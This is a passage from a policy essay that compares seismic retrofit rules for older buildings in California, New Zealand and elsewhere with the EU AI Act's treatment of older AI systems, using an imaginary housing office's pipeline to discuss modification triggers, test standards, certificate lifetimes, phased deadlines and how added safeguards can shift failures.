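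American law offers a way to settle such questions in advance for medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan of future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it keeps to the plan. For instance, a company might get approval to retrain a scan-reading program on new images, provided each new version passes a stated accuracy test.

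The EU's definition of a substantial modification leaves out changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment. But only a provider that has gone through the assessment can use this exclusion. The owner of an exempt system has no approved plan and has to guess whether each change will end the exemption. Regulators could approve a list of routine updates for such owners in exchange for test results and a date for full compliance. That would bring some older systems under supervision earlier, though it would take staff time that regulators may not have.

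### The housing office under Article 111

Suppose the imaginary housing office is in the EU and its pipeline is high-risk. The Act counts a public authority as a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The office combined the scoring model, the summaries and the agent, so it is probably the pipeline's provider as well as its deployer. The pipeline went into service before 2 December 2027, so it starts out exempt.

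In 2028, a manager who finds the summaries too long rewrites the prompt to limit them to 200 words. No component changes, but the tighter limit may well make the summariser omit more medical facts, including the doctor's note on page nine. Whether the change is significant depends on its effect, which the office could measure by running 200 old applications through both prompts and counting the omissions. An edit that only corrected the spelling of the office's address would not need this test.

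Next, the company that sells the summaries switches to a new version of its language model, perhaps without telling the office. Article 111 applies to systems that "are subject to" significant changes, without specifying who makes them, so the supplier's update could end the exemption even though the office did nothing. Recital 39 places the resulting duties on the provider, which here is probably the office. The office has never tested its summaries, so it would have no earlier results to compare with the new version's. It should at least ask for a contract that requires notice of such updates.

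Replacing the agent is the clearest case for ending the exemption if the new agent does more than the old one. An agent that can also reject incomplete applications takes over decisions that staff used to make, and the office would struggle to argue that this change is insignificant. If the new agent only writes the same letters from the same scores, the office has a better case for keeping the exemption.

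The Act's definition of an AI system also does not specify where one system ends and another begins. If the agent counts as a separate system, it might have to comply as a new high-risk system while the 2019 scoring model behind it stays exempt. The office would then have a well-documented agent sending out refusals based on an untested score. Portland avoids this problem by requiring the owner to bring the entire building up to standard once a change of use crosses the threshold. A regulator could treat a connected pipeline as one system for the same reason.

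Small changes are likely to cause more trouble than any single replacement. Over two years the office might edit its prompts forty times and accept six model updates, none of them significant alone. Portland's method of adding up changes since a fixed date would deal with this, because an official would compare the current pipeline with the one in use on 2 December 2027 instead of with last month's version. To make that comparison possible, the office has to save its prompts, settings, model versions and a set of test results before the cut-off, which takes little work.

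Because the office is a public authority, its exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Until then, it has a reason to put off improvements, because changing the design could end the exemption sooner. Holding every refusal until a caseworker has read the file would protect applicants, but it would also change the design, so a cautious lawyer might advise the office to wait. A private recruitment firm with a similarly haphazard pipeline has no final date, so it could keep rejecting job applicants with its 2027 design for as long as the software runs.

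## How much safety a retrofit must deliver

Once a deadline or trigger brings an older building under the law, lawmakers usually require less of it than the code requires of new buildings. The aim is for people to get out alive, even if the owner has to demolish the building afterwards. New Zealand's earthquake engineers support this lower aim in NZSEE's *Submission on the Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026), but want the government to be open about it. A limited retrofit reduces the risk to life but may not reduce damage or keep the building usable.

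### Percentages of different things

Filippova and colleagues report that retrofits must reach about 75 percent of the current code in California, 80 percent in Taiwan and 33 percent in New Zealand. They call New Zealand's level unusually low but warn that such comparisons are difficult, as a calculation later in their review illustrates.

Los Angeles and San Francisco require an ordinary unreinforced masonry building to withstand a sideways force equal to 10 percent of its weight. For a similar building in Wellington, the reviewers calculated New Zealand's design force as 94.4 percent of the weight (a local hazard factor of 0.4, multiplied by 2.36 for the way such buildings respond on that soil). Engineers may divide this by three if the building won't fail in a brittle way, because brick buildings absorb much of the shaking. The result is 31.5 percent of the weight, so the California requirement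 is about 32 percent of the New Zealand one.

By this calculation, California requires about as much of its brick buildings as New Zealand does. The reviewers say the calculation doesn't merit close scrutiny, and it assumes that the three cities face similar earthquakes. The calculation is still a good reason not to rank the countries by their headline percentages. The 75 percent figure fits other Californian buildings better, such as the soft-story blocks in Los Angeles.

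A higher standard can also lead to demolitions, and the reviewers link the levels in Taiwan and Japan to a significant number of them. Los Angeles limits the burden by setting a higher standard only for buildings whose collapse would do more harm. Its essential brick buildings must withstand a force equal to 18.6 percent of their weight, nearly twice the figure for ordinary buildings.

### Bolts Plus

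San Francisco's 1992 ordinance on retrofitting brick buildings offered some owners a cheaper method called Bolts Plus. Builders fix the walls to the floors and roof with two sets of bolts, one to stop the walls pulling away and the other to carry sideways force between floor and wall. They also brace the parapets and any wall that is too tall for its thickness. They don't have to bring the whole building up to a calculated strength.

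Because the method relies on the strength already in the building, the eligibility rules are strict:

- The building has no more than six stories and no soft or weak story, unless the owner corrects it.
- Its floors and roof are wooden, and its mortar passes a strength test (30 pounds per square inch).
- Wooden cross walls stand no more than 40 feet apart.
- At least two lines of wall or frame resist shaking in each direction, and solid brick makes up at least 40 percent of the length of any brick wall counted among them.
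- It contains no school and no assembly hall for 300 or more people.
- If it shares a wall with a neighbour, the neighbouring building also qualifies and its owner agrees.

Seattle has considered a similar method for years. A 2019 study for the city, which Filippova and colleagues summarise, put the average cost per square foot at $32 for Bolts Plus, $35 with an added frame or wall for open shopfronts, and $95 for a full engineered retrofit. About 59 percent of the 944 buildings in the study could use one of the two cheaper options. The saving is somewhat smaller than these prices suggest, because the buildings that need full retrofits are also more difficult to retrofit.

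The evidence that Bolts Plus works is weak. Northern California's structural engineers opposed it as insufficient. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, investigators concluded that partial retrofits of this kind had not performed markedly better than bracing the parapets alone. The method was a political compromise, because building owners in San Francisco, especially in poorer districts, had fought the stricter standard. Filippova and colleagues now consider it effectively obsolete in California.

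Targeted retrofits in Taiwan did better. A team NZSEE sent there after the 2024 Hualien earthquake concluded that they had significantly reduced the risk to life. A limited standard can evidently save lives if the work targets the part of the building that would kill people.

The imaginary housing office needs to prevent wrong refusals, so the caseworker's check on every refusal would be the equivalent of a life-safety retrofit. The summaries would still omit facts, and the office would lose some of the speed it bought the software for. Like Bolts Plus, the check would need eligibility rules, because it would suit an office with thirty refusals a week but not one with three thousand and the same staff.

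### Oakland's two levels

In 1993, Oakland required Bolts Plus as a minimum and offered a stricter model code as a voluntary alternative. Many of its 1,612 brick buildings stood in poorer areas, and officials feared that a high standard would provoke opposition and leave most of the buildings without any retrofit. By 2006, owners had brought 1,107 buildings up to the minimum and 222 up to the higher standard, and had demolished 106.

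Only buildings retrofitted to the higher standard, rather than the minimum, came off the city's hazard list and were exempt from any further earthquake legislation for 15 years.

This seems a fair way to apply a low standard, because the owner can do affordable work while tenants and buyers can still see that the building isn't fully strengthened. Seattle is more generous and offers its assurance about future mandates for either of its two retrofit methods, including the one modelled on Bolts Plus. A draft law in Taiwan would mark each building to show whether engineers have evaluated it, the owner has fixed one major weakness, or the full retrofit is complete.

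Berkeley's record is evidence that a city can set a high standard and still get most of the affected buildings strengthened. It required the stricter code for all but simple brick buildings of one or two stories, and by 2006 owners had strengthened 547 of 591 buildings and demolished one. But Berkeley had a third as many of these buildings as Oakland, it enforced its deadlines closely, and its voters approved special taxes for safety work on public buildings.

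### New Zealand narrows its mandate

BRANZ's *A risk-based approach to earthquake-prone buildings* explains how New Zealand's 2017 system rated buildings of many types across the whole country. An engineer scored the parts of a building separately against the standard for new buildings, and the lowest score among the parts that posed a significant risk to life became the building's rating. A building rated below 34 percent was "earthquake-prone", and its owner had to strengthen or demolish it by a deadline.

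Owners got little public money for this work. According to Engineering New Zealand's presentation *Changes to the earthquake-prone building system* (2025), they had strengthened or demolished some 1,500 buildings, but a government review found that the work was often unaffordable. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Shake-up of quake strengthening laws*, nearly 6,000 buildings still needed the work. In November 2024 the government gave most owners four more years.

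In September 2026, parliament unanimously passed a law that confines the system to two types of building: unreinforced masonry, and buildings of concrete or other heavy materials with at least three storeys. The law also removes Auckland and other areas of low earthquake hazard. News Wire's *Thousands of New Zealand buildings no longer need earthquake strengthening* (2026) reports that about 2,900 buildings, or 55 percent, will leave the register. Most of the changes start on 1 July 2027. From then on, the owner of a listed building will have to display a warning sign, secure the façade, or carry out a targeted retrofit, depending on the building's type and location.

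Ministers argued that the old requirements were making some buildings more dangerous. In the National Party's *Earthquake-prone buildings Bill passes first reading* (2025), minister Chris Penk said that strengthening a building could cost millions and that some owners couldn't afford even to demolish. Their buildings stood empty and decayed, which made them a greater danger to passers-by. The New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026) estimates that the law will save NZ$8.2 billion.

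The law also abolishes the percentage rating. Some owners had paid for repeated assessments to get a better rating, according to the first-reading speech in Scoop's *Building (Earthquake-Prone Buildings) Amendment Bill*. Megan Boston, an engineer at the University of Waikato, said in the Science Media Centre's *Quake-prone buildings redefined* (2025) that many people mistook the rating for a direct measure of safety, when it was a rough estimate of relative risk.

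Most of the engineers who commented welcomed the simpler system, but several had reservations. Santiago Pujol of the University of Canterbury pointed out that a building taken off the register keeps its defects, and warned that owners may again do nothing if they lack finance. NZSEE objected to leaving out Auckland, where about a third of the population lives. The hazard there is low, but many people could die if a large, badly designed building failed in moderate shaking. NZSEE also feared that owners in places such as Dunedin would delay work, hoping the rules would ease again.

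Families of earthquake victims objected more strongly. Maan Alkaisi, whose wife died when the CTV building collapsed in Christchurch in 2011, told RNZ (2025) that the change "will definitely increase the risk to human lives". Penk replied that councils could still act against a building with faulty engineering, like the CTV building. The new law keeps this power, but a council must first consult the owner and get the ministry's agreement. NZSEE had warned that the power wouldn't lead anyone to look for such buildings systematically.

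A standard that thousands of owners couldn't afford to meet is hard to defend, and many of the removed buildings probably posed little danger. But taking a building off the register also removes information. This matters more in New Zealand than in California, because New Zealanders can't sue a negligent owner over an injury. NZSEE wanted warning notices to stay on any building with an identified earthquake risk, an approach closer to Oakland's. An AI regulator that finds a standard too expensive could likewise reduce the compulsory work and keep the system on a public list with its known faults.

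### What a rule can demand of an AI system

Engineers can express a wall's strength as a force, but AI safety has no common unit. A regulator can still choose how strong the evidence of safety must be. The table ranks five kinds of demand from weakest to strongest.

| Demand | Example at the housing office | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A description of the pipeline, its data and its risks | The description is accurate and the pipeline is bad |
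| A process | A yearly review by someone outside the three projects | The reviewer finds faults and the office keeps them |
| A test score | No more than 2 summaries in 200 omit a medical need | The office picks easy files |
| A statistical bound | With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 2 percent of summaries omit one | Next year's applications differ from the sample |
| A proof of a narrow property | The software cannot send a refusal without a recorded approval | The caseworker approves without reading |

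The strongest evidence doesn't always give the most protection. A programmer may be able to prove that the system follows the rule about approvals, which concerns a few lines of ordinary software. But no one can prove that a summary includes everything important, because "important" has no exact definition. A regulator who insisted on proof would get it only for the properties that are easy to prove, so the best requirement for the housing office would probably combine a proof about approvals with a test of the summaries.

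New Zealand's experience suggests two precautions for test scores. The regulator should choose the test files, or at least make the office report every attempt, so that the office can't keep testing until it gets a good result. The score should also cover the whole pipeline. New Zealand rated a building by its worst part, but if the housing office rated its system that way, it would report one component's 3 percent error rate instead of the roughly 9 percent that applicants face.

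Vought's memo, which sets out the US federal rules for high-impact AI, requires agencies to test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, have an uninvolved colleague review it, monitor the results, train the operators and give people a way to appeal. An agency without access to the model must test it from outside, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers. The memo sets no pass mark. It requires a plan to stop using AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but leaves the agency to decide what level is appropriate.

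The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are slightly closer to a measurable standard. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and test the system against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. But the Act doesn't give a figure for that level, and the technical standards that might supply one are late, so for now providers largely decide for themselves what is good enough.

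Both sets of rules reasonably leave out numbers, since no single figure would make sense for all AI. A 2 percent error rate could be excellent for sorting mail and terrible for refusing housing applications. Regulators could still set figures for particular uses, as Los Angeles does for different classes of building.

### Recital 12 and a standard that moves

The EU's new ban on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, also covers older image generators, so their providers may have to retrofit them. Systems made for this purpose are banned outright. For other systems, recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation says that the ban applies if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

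A safeguard must be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate, it must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output, so a provider can't defend a filter that fails by pointing out that competitors use the same one. The recital lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output, but doesn't require a specific one.

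On the ranking above, this is similar to requiring a test score without setting a pass mark. "Demonstrably" requires evidence of results, which is more than the US memo requires. "Sufficiently" doesn't specify an amount, so a provider may learn how much is enough only when a regulator says it has done too little.

The reference to the state of the art is the biggest difference from building law. When Palo Alto had its older buildings evaluated in the 1980s, the council chose the 1973 code as the standard over the stricter 1985 one. A standard like that changes only when lawmakers change it. Under recital 12, the required level of safety rises whenever the industry develops better safeguards, so a provider that complied last year may fall short this year without having changed anything.

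A moving standard suits this kind of harm because people who want abusive images look for ways around a filter and share what they find. The recital therefore covers foreseeable attempts at circumvention "without significant technical modification". Rewording a request until the filter misses it would presumably count, but retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals probably would not. The provider must also respond to misuse that it observes or learns about, as far as is reasonable given how it released the system.

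The vagueness is a problem, particularly for small providers, which may not know what the leading companies do. The recital also doesn't settle what happens if the best available safeguards still let too many abusive images through. The adequacy test seems to bar the provider from offering the system at all, but the word "reasonable" may mean that it doesn't have to achieve the impossible. The European Parliament and Council defend the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business partly on the grounds that it requires only reasonable and adequate measures. A fixed failure rate would be clearer, but it could be out of date within months, and lawmakers would have to state publicly how many abusive images they would tolerate.

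### How long an AI certificate should last

Oakland could promise 15 years because a strengthened brick building changes slowly, but the housing office keeps editing its prompts. Four years is a long time for a pipeline built on a rented language model, yet Article 44 of the AI Act lets a certificate from an outside assessor last up to four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. The assessor can renew the certificate after another assessment.

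A certificate should therefore end when the system changes enough to undermine the evidence for it. Vought's memo usefully defines a "significant modification" as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that alters its impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. This covers a new model version as well as changes outside the software, such as the housing office starting to receive applications in a language in which it has never tested the system.

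An end date is still necessary because some changes go unnoticed and attackers improve even when the system stays the same. The memo requires officials to certify every year that a waiver from its safety practices is still valid. A year would also be a sensible limit on how long a test score remains valid. The proof about approvals could last longer if nobody changes the code that enforces the rule or gives the agent another way to send letters.

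Short-lived certificates would be expensive if every renewal required a full assessment. The office could instead rerun its 200 old applications after each change and draw a fresh sample once a year, so that nobody tunes the prompts to the old files.

Protecting owners from new demands, as Oakland did for 15 years, is separate from deciding how long evidence stays valid. A regulator could promise the housing office not to tighten its required error rate for five years, and still ask it to show every year that it meets that rate. The office could then plan its spending, and applicants would not have to rely on a five-year-old test. Even a five-year promise would be a mistake for safeguards against deliberate abuse, because it would tell attackers how long the defences would stay the same.

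## Setting deadlines in phases

When a city orders thousands of owners to strengthen their buildings, they can't all finish at the same time, because engineers, builders and plan checkers are in short supply and many owners need time to borrow the money. Californian cities therefore start with the riskiest buildings and split the work into steps with separate deadlines. Lawmakers also set deadlines for California's hospitals and for high-risk AI in the EU, but later moved those dates.

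### Los Angeles in 1981

The ordinance that Los Angeles passed in 1981 covered 8,079 unreinforced masonry buildings. It sorted them by use and by number of occupants, as Filippova and colleagues set out:

| Class | Buildings | Owner notified | Time to finish after notice | Time to finish with anchors in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Hospitals, fire and police stations, emergency centres | Within 3 months | 3 years | 4 years |
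| High risk | 100 or more occupants | 3 months to 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Medium risk | 20 to 99 occupants | 1 to 3¼ years | 3 years | 8 to 9 years |
| Low risk | Fewer than 20 occupants | 3¼ to 4 years | 3 years | 10 years |

The city offered owners extra time to finish the rest of a retrofit if they installed anchors, the bolts that tie a brick wall to the floors and roof, within a year. It also spread out its own work by starting to notify owners of buildings in the lowest class just as the last essential buildings without anchors reached their deadline.

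Los Angeles ranked buildings by the people at risk and ignored differences in strength. Long Beach's 1976 ordinance used an index that combined a building's use, its resistance to earthquakes and the number of lives at risk. Owners of the worst 10 percent had to start work as soon as the city notified them in January 1981, the next 30 percent had until 1985, and the rest had until 1991. Long Beach's index is a better measure of danger, but someone has to judge the resistance of every building, and Los Angeles had more than eight times as many as Long Beach.

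The anchor offer could increase total risk if the anchors didn't work well enough. If each year a building stands without a retrofit counts as one unit of risk, an owner in the lowest class who takes the full three years accumulates three units. An owner who installs anchors after one year and finishes the retrofit after ten accumulates one unit, plus nine years of whatever risk the anchors leave. The second owner accumulates less risk only if anchors remove more than about 78 percent of the risk that a full retrofit would remove. The break-even figure is 60 percent for high-risk buildings and 33 percent for essential ones.

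Anchors alone probably fall short of 78 percent, because partial retrofits did poorly in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. But many owners of small buildings could not have paid for a full retrofit in three years, and would often have missed the deadline or demolished the building instead. By 2006 owners had strengthened 6,133 of the buildings and demolished 1,942, and only four showed no progress.

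### The risk of waiting

Suppose a damaging earthquake has a 2 percent chance of striking a city in any given year, regardless of what happened in other years. The chance of having none in *T* years is 0.98^*T*, so the chance of at least one before a deadline *T* years away is 1 − 0.98^*T*. That is 13 percent over the seven years Los Angeles gives owners to retrofit soft-story buildings, and 40 percent over the 25 years it gives owners to retrofit non-ductile concrete buildings.

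After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, Los Angeles cut its time limit for brick buildings from 15 years to 10. On the same assumptions, that lowered the chance of an earthquake before the deadline from 26 percent to 18 percent.

The 2 percent figure is an illustration, since the real figure depends on the city and on how much shaking counts as damaging. The formula also assumes every owner finishes on the last day, so it overstates the danger if many finish early.

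### Which job to do first

Starting with the most dangerous building can be a mistake when jobs compete for the same workers. Suppose a city has one crew and two jobs. Job A takes four years and removes 10 units of yearly risk when complete. Job B takes one year and removes 6.

If the crew starts with A, the risk from A lasts four years (40 units) and the risk from B lasts five (30 units), for a total of 70. If it starts with B, the risk from B lasts one year (6 units) and the risk from A lasts five (50 units), for a total of 56. The city is safer if the crew starts with the less dangerous building.

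The general rule is to divide the risk a job removes by the years of work it takes, and to start with the job that has the highest result. Job A removes 10 units of risk in four years, or 2.5 per year of work, and job B removes 6 in one year, so B goes first. The rule works because each job delays the other. Doing A first delays B by four years at 6 units a year, which adds 24 units of risk. Doing B first delays A by one year at 10 units a year, which adds only 10, or 14 fewer.

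San Francisco has been planning a retrofit programme for concrete buildings, and Saiyed reports a concern that giving non-ductile concrete buildings the same timetable as tilt-ups, which have walls of precast concrete panels, could delay the tilt-ups' simpler retrofits. Separate timetables would let owners finish the simpler work sooner.

The rule matters less where each owner can hire a separate crew, because then nobody has to wait. It could also leave a large, difficult hospital until last, which few voters would accept. For AI, the scarce workers would probably be people who can test a pipeline properly. A regulator with few of them might do more good in a year by checking twenty simple systems than by checking one complicated one, depending on how many people each system affects.

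### Plans, permits and completion

Los Angeles splits its seven-year limit for soft-story buildings into steps, and now allows longer for the first two than the 2015 ordinance did. Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) gives the position on 1 February 2024 for the 12,347 buildings then in the programme:

| Step | Time allowed | Buildings | Share |
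|---|---|---|---|
| Owner has submitted plans | 2 years | 11,779 | 95% |
| City has issued permits | 3.5 years | 10,970 | 89% |
| Owner has a certificate of compliance | 7 years | 9,377 | 76% |

Because each step had its own deadline, officials knew that of the 2,970 unfinished buildings, 1,593 had permits, 809 had plans but no permit, and 568 had no plans. With a single deadline, they would have known only the total. An owner with a permit may be waiting for a builder or a loan, but one who has ignored the order for years probably needs a visit from an inspector.

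Completing the early steps is a poor predictor of who will finish. Across the city's fifteen council districts, the share of buildings with plans varied little, from 90 to 98 percent, but the share with certificates varied more, from 67 to 81 percent. The department counts all unfinished buildings as "pending", so the figures don't separate late owners from any who still had time. The certificate shares may also be slightly too low, since the city's retrofit records in early 2024 listed some strengthened buildings as unstrengthened.

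San Francisco started two years earlier. By 2025, 94 percent of its roughly 4,900 soft-story buildings had complied, according to Saiyed. Owners there also had up to seven years to comply, with deadlines staggered by building size.

A set of plans doesn't make a building safer, whereas the anchors of 1981 gave some protection at once. An AI regulator could use both kinds of step. An inventory entry and test results would show whether a deployer was making progress, and an early safeguard would protect people in the meantime. If the early steps were all paperwork, a deployer could complete them all without protecting anybody.

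### The Acorn Building

On 22 December 2003, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck near San Simeon, on California's central coast, with four seconds of strong shaking. Owners had retrofitted nine of the 53 unreinforced masonry buildings in downtown Paso Robles, according to the California Seismic Safety Commission's *Findings and Recommendations from the San Simeon Earthquake of December 22, 2003* (2004). None of the nine suffered major damage, while many of the other 44 were beyond repair. The commission noted that shaking this strong occurs somewhere in California every few years.

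Jennifer Myrick and Marilyn Frost-Zafuto were working in a clothing store in the Acorn Building, which was 111 years old and had not been retrofitted. They ran into the street, where part of the building fell on them and killed them.

The building's owners had not missed any deadline. In November 1993 the city had told them to retrofit within 15 years, and in 1998 it extended the deadline to 2018. An engineer had since given them a report on the building's weaknesses, with plans for the work. Even the original deadline, in late 2008, would have come too late for the two women.

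Their families sued, and a jury found the owners negligent and awarded $1.9 million. The owners appealed, arguing that they had no duty to retrofit until 2018. Writing for the California appeal court in *Myrick v. Mastagni*, Gilbert (2010) rejected the argument. A safety law usually sets a minimum, and a reasonable owner may have to do more. The ordinance required work "within" the time limit and did not discourage owners from finishing early. Excusing owners until the last day "would frustrate the very policy that the provision was designed to promote".

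An owner who waits is not necessarily negligent. The jury was free to consider the ordinance in the owners' favour, and these owners had known for years that their building was potentially hazardous. Owners elsewhere, as in New Zealand, may face no such claim. In California, though, the ruling gives owners a reason to act before the deadline, which partly offsets the danger of setting a distant one.

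The reasoning might extend to AI systems that injure people, but the court allowed for exceptions. It distinguished an earlier case about medicine labels, in which federal regulators had prescribed the wording of the warnings. A city council choosing a date lacked comparable expertise. An AI company that followed detailed instructions from a specialist regulator would therefore have a better defence than one that had only waited for a start date.

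### California's hospitals

After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, California required existing hospitals to meet two standards. Their buildings must stay standing in an earthquake, and they must still work afterwards. KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* reports that the first standard originally had a deadline of 2008 and the second has one of 2030.

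Legislators have extended the first deadline repeatedly. *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, a page from the state's hospital agency, HCAI, lists more than a dozen amending laws since 2000. Some hospitals already had until 2013 when a 2007 law gave public hospitals and those in financial hardship until 2020. A 2011 law allowed extensions of up to seven years, depending on the building's strength, the community's need for the hospital and the owner's finances. A 2018 law allowed extensions beyond 2020, until July 2022 for a retrofit or replacement and January 2025 for a rebuild.

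Most hospitals eventually met the first standard, and in late 2024 only about 20 still had a building that fell short of it. Far fewer meet the second, with 674 buildings at 251 of the state's 410 hospitals falling short. Many of these buildings are like part of one Alameda County hospital that, according to HCAI's *Extensions for Hospital Buildings* (2026), "does not significantly jeopardize life, but may not be repairable or functional" after an earthquake.

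In 2024 the legislature passed a bill, with no votes against it, that would have let any hospital apply for up to five more years. The governor vetoed it, saying that extensions should go only to hospitals with a proven need and a clear plan. He signed a narrower law that lets small, rural and some other hospitals get up to three years beyond 1 January 2030 if they submit a plan with milestones. A further two years are possible for financial need or construction delays, according to the California Hospital Association's *2024 legislative scorecard* (2024).

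The 2030 date still stands, with just over three years to go. In *Suffolk sees hospital construction crunch ahead of California's earthquake rule* (Obando, 2026), two executives at the builder Suffolk warn that the deadline is straining equipment deliveries and prices. Such strain is to be expected when hundreds of owners share a deadline and many have waited. *Hospital seismic retrofit estimated at $20 million, district weighs credit line* (The Mendocino Voice, 2026) reports that a health district on the Mendocino coast facing a $20 million retrofit was considering a line of credit and hoped for a building permit by the end of 2026.

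Ventura County plans to close Santa Paula Hospital instead. Officials say they have no money for a new hospital, and residents object that the proposed alternative has no emergency room (Orozco, 2026, *Santa Paula Hospital will close with no plans for a replacement*). By November, some of the staff had organised a town hall meeting to protest (Orozco, 2026, *Some health care professionals holding town hall to protest plans to close*). The state's deadline is meant to ensure that hospitals can treat people after an earthquake, but it may leave Santa Paula without a hospital even before an earthquake happens.

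The hospital association says that closures like this will spread unless hospitals get more time. A nurses' union leader replied in 2024 that hospitals had already had 30 years. Both have a point, but the general extensions were a mistake because they led owners to expect another and gave nothing to hospitals that had paid for the work on time. The 2024 law is better because a hospital has to show a plan before it gets more time. Assuming, as before, a 2 percent chance each year, a damaging earthquake has a 52 percent chance of striking any one place in the 36 years from 1994 to 2030.

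### The EU moves its dates

The European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements 25 days before they were due to apply, in a regulation dated 8 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Besides the late technical standards, they cited delays in setting up both the national authorities meant to supervise providers and the arrangements for assessing providers' systems.

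This is a stronger case for delay than the hospitals had, since providers couldn't be expected to follow standards that nobody had written. In 2025, San José postponed its soft-story mandate to April 2026 for a similar reason. Saiyed attributes the postponement mainly to the loss of a $33 million federal grant that would have helped Californian owners pay for retrofits.

The EU could have kept some of the original timetable. A provider doesn't need a technical standard to write down what its system is for, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. Lawmakers could have required this record from August 2026 and postponed only the duties that depend on standards, much as Los Angeles requires plans for building retrofits years before the construction work. Instead they postponed nearly all of the high-risk requirements together. With a partial start, companies would have had to redo some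 paperwork once the standards arrived, but regulators would have learned how many systems to expect.

The AI Act is phased in another way, with its first bans taking effect in February 2025, well before the high-risk requirements. This fits the rule about risk removed per year of work, because a company can usually stop a forbidden practice faster than it can document and test a complicated system.

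The new dates depend on the authorities finishing their own work. Under the regulation, the European Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product safety laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after they are sold. The second date leaves providers of systems for listed uses only three months to apply the guidance. If the technical standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement.

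### When the model goes before the deadline

Seven years is about 8 percent of the average age of Portland's brick buildings. If a provider withdraws a language model after two years, 8 percent of the model's time in use is about two months.

Suppose the imaginary housing office starts using a new model for its summaries just before 2 December 2027, and the supplier retires it two years later. As a public authority, the office has until 2 August 2030 to comply with the high-risk requirements. The model would be retired eight months before that deadline, so the office might never have to show that the model was safe, unless some other change ended the exemption early. The scoring model that the analysts built in 2019 runs on the office's own computers and could still be in use at the deadline.

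A deadline for AI should therefore apply to what the pipeline does, whichever models it uses at the time. A regulator could require the office to bring wrong refusals below a certain rate by a set date and keep them there. The office could then run its most expensive tests when a new model comes in, rather than pay to test one that is about to be replaced.

The harm from ordinary errors also grows with every month of delay. A weak building may stand harmlessly for decades until an earthquake comes, but the housing office's pipeline makes mistakes every week. If the office handles 1,000 applications a year and about 9 percent go wrong at some stage, the 32 months between December 2027 and August 2030 would produce about 240 faulty cases. Some AI risks, such as an attacker taking control of the agent, are more like earthquakes.

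The best schedule for the office would probably resemble the 1981 offer on anchors. The regulator could give the office a month to start holding every refusal until a caseworker has read the file and, in return, two years to test and repair the rest of the pipeline. If the office declined to add the hold, it would get only six months for everything. As in Los Angeles, the longer period is worth granting only if caseworkers catch most of the wrong refusals. The regulator could check this after the first few months by having someone else reread a sample of the files.

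## Adding safeguards around an existing pipeline

A safeguard added to an AI pipeline can move a failure instead of removing it, and a pipeline that grew by accident has no plans to show where the failure will go. Retrofitting a soft-story building carries a similar risk. The owner usually strengthens the ground floor and leaves the apartments above it as they are. A weak ground floor gives way before the full force of an earthquake reaches the floors above, but one that has been made too strong passes more of that force upwards, so the next-weakest floor may fail instead.

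### The next-weakest floor

Engineers deal with this problem by limiting the retrofit. *Guidance and Recommendations for the Seismic Evaluation and Retrofit* (2023), prepared by the Applied Technology Council for the US disaster agency FEMA, describes a method that strengthens the ground floor enough to protect the building from collapse without overloading the floors above. It explains that weak upper floors physically limit how much the ground floor can be strengthened. An owner who wants to go beyond that limit has to strengthen the apartments too, at a much higher cost.

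Jennings, Ziaei and colleagues (2015), in *Full-Scale Experimental Investigation of Second-Story Collapse Behavior in a Woodframe Building*, used a full-size, three-story wooden building to test what happens when an owner strengthens the ground floor too much. The damage moved upstairs, but the old upper floors collapsed only in shaking about 125 to 150 percent as strong as the "maximum considered earthquake", a very severe level that US engineers use in design. Moving a failure can therefore be a large improvement, as long as the new weak point can withstand much more than the old one.

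Cities also disagree about how much of the ground floor to strengthen. Many in Southern California let owners strengthen only the open side, where the cars go in, while many in Northern California require work on the whole floor. After modelling 122 variants of these buildings, FEMA recommended strengthening the whole floor where practicable. Where it isn't, FEMA wants engineers to check every outside wall, not just the open one. Similarly, an AI deployer can put a filter on the most visible weak spot or check everything connected to it.

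### How a change spreads

Problems in a pipeline spread through its data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, is the standard account of how systems built around trained models become hard to change safely. One cause is the "undeclared consumer", a person or program that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing.

Suppose the emergency accommodation team at the housing office copies urgency scores from a shared spreadsheet and offers a room to anyone who scores above 80. The analysts who run the scoring model don't know this. Worried about wrong refusals, they add ten points to every score so that fewer applicants fall below the refusal threshold. Refusals drop as intended, but more applicants now score above 80, and the emergency team runs out of rooms.

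Correcting flaws in shared data can also make a model's output worse, because the model adapted to those flaws during training. If clerks in 2019 habitually rounded incomes down, the scoring model learned from rounded figures. A script that copies exact incomes is more accurate, but the model will then treat applicants as slightly better off than they are.

Sculley and colleagues summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They warned that improving one model can make a whole system less accurate if its remaining errors overlap more with the other models' errors. They suggested keeping a frozen copy of any input that might change and using it until someone has checked the new version. But the frozen copy goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain both versions.

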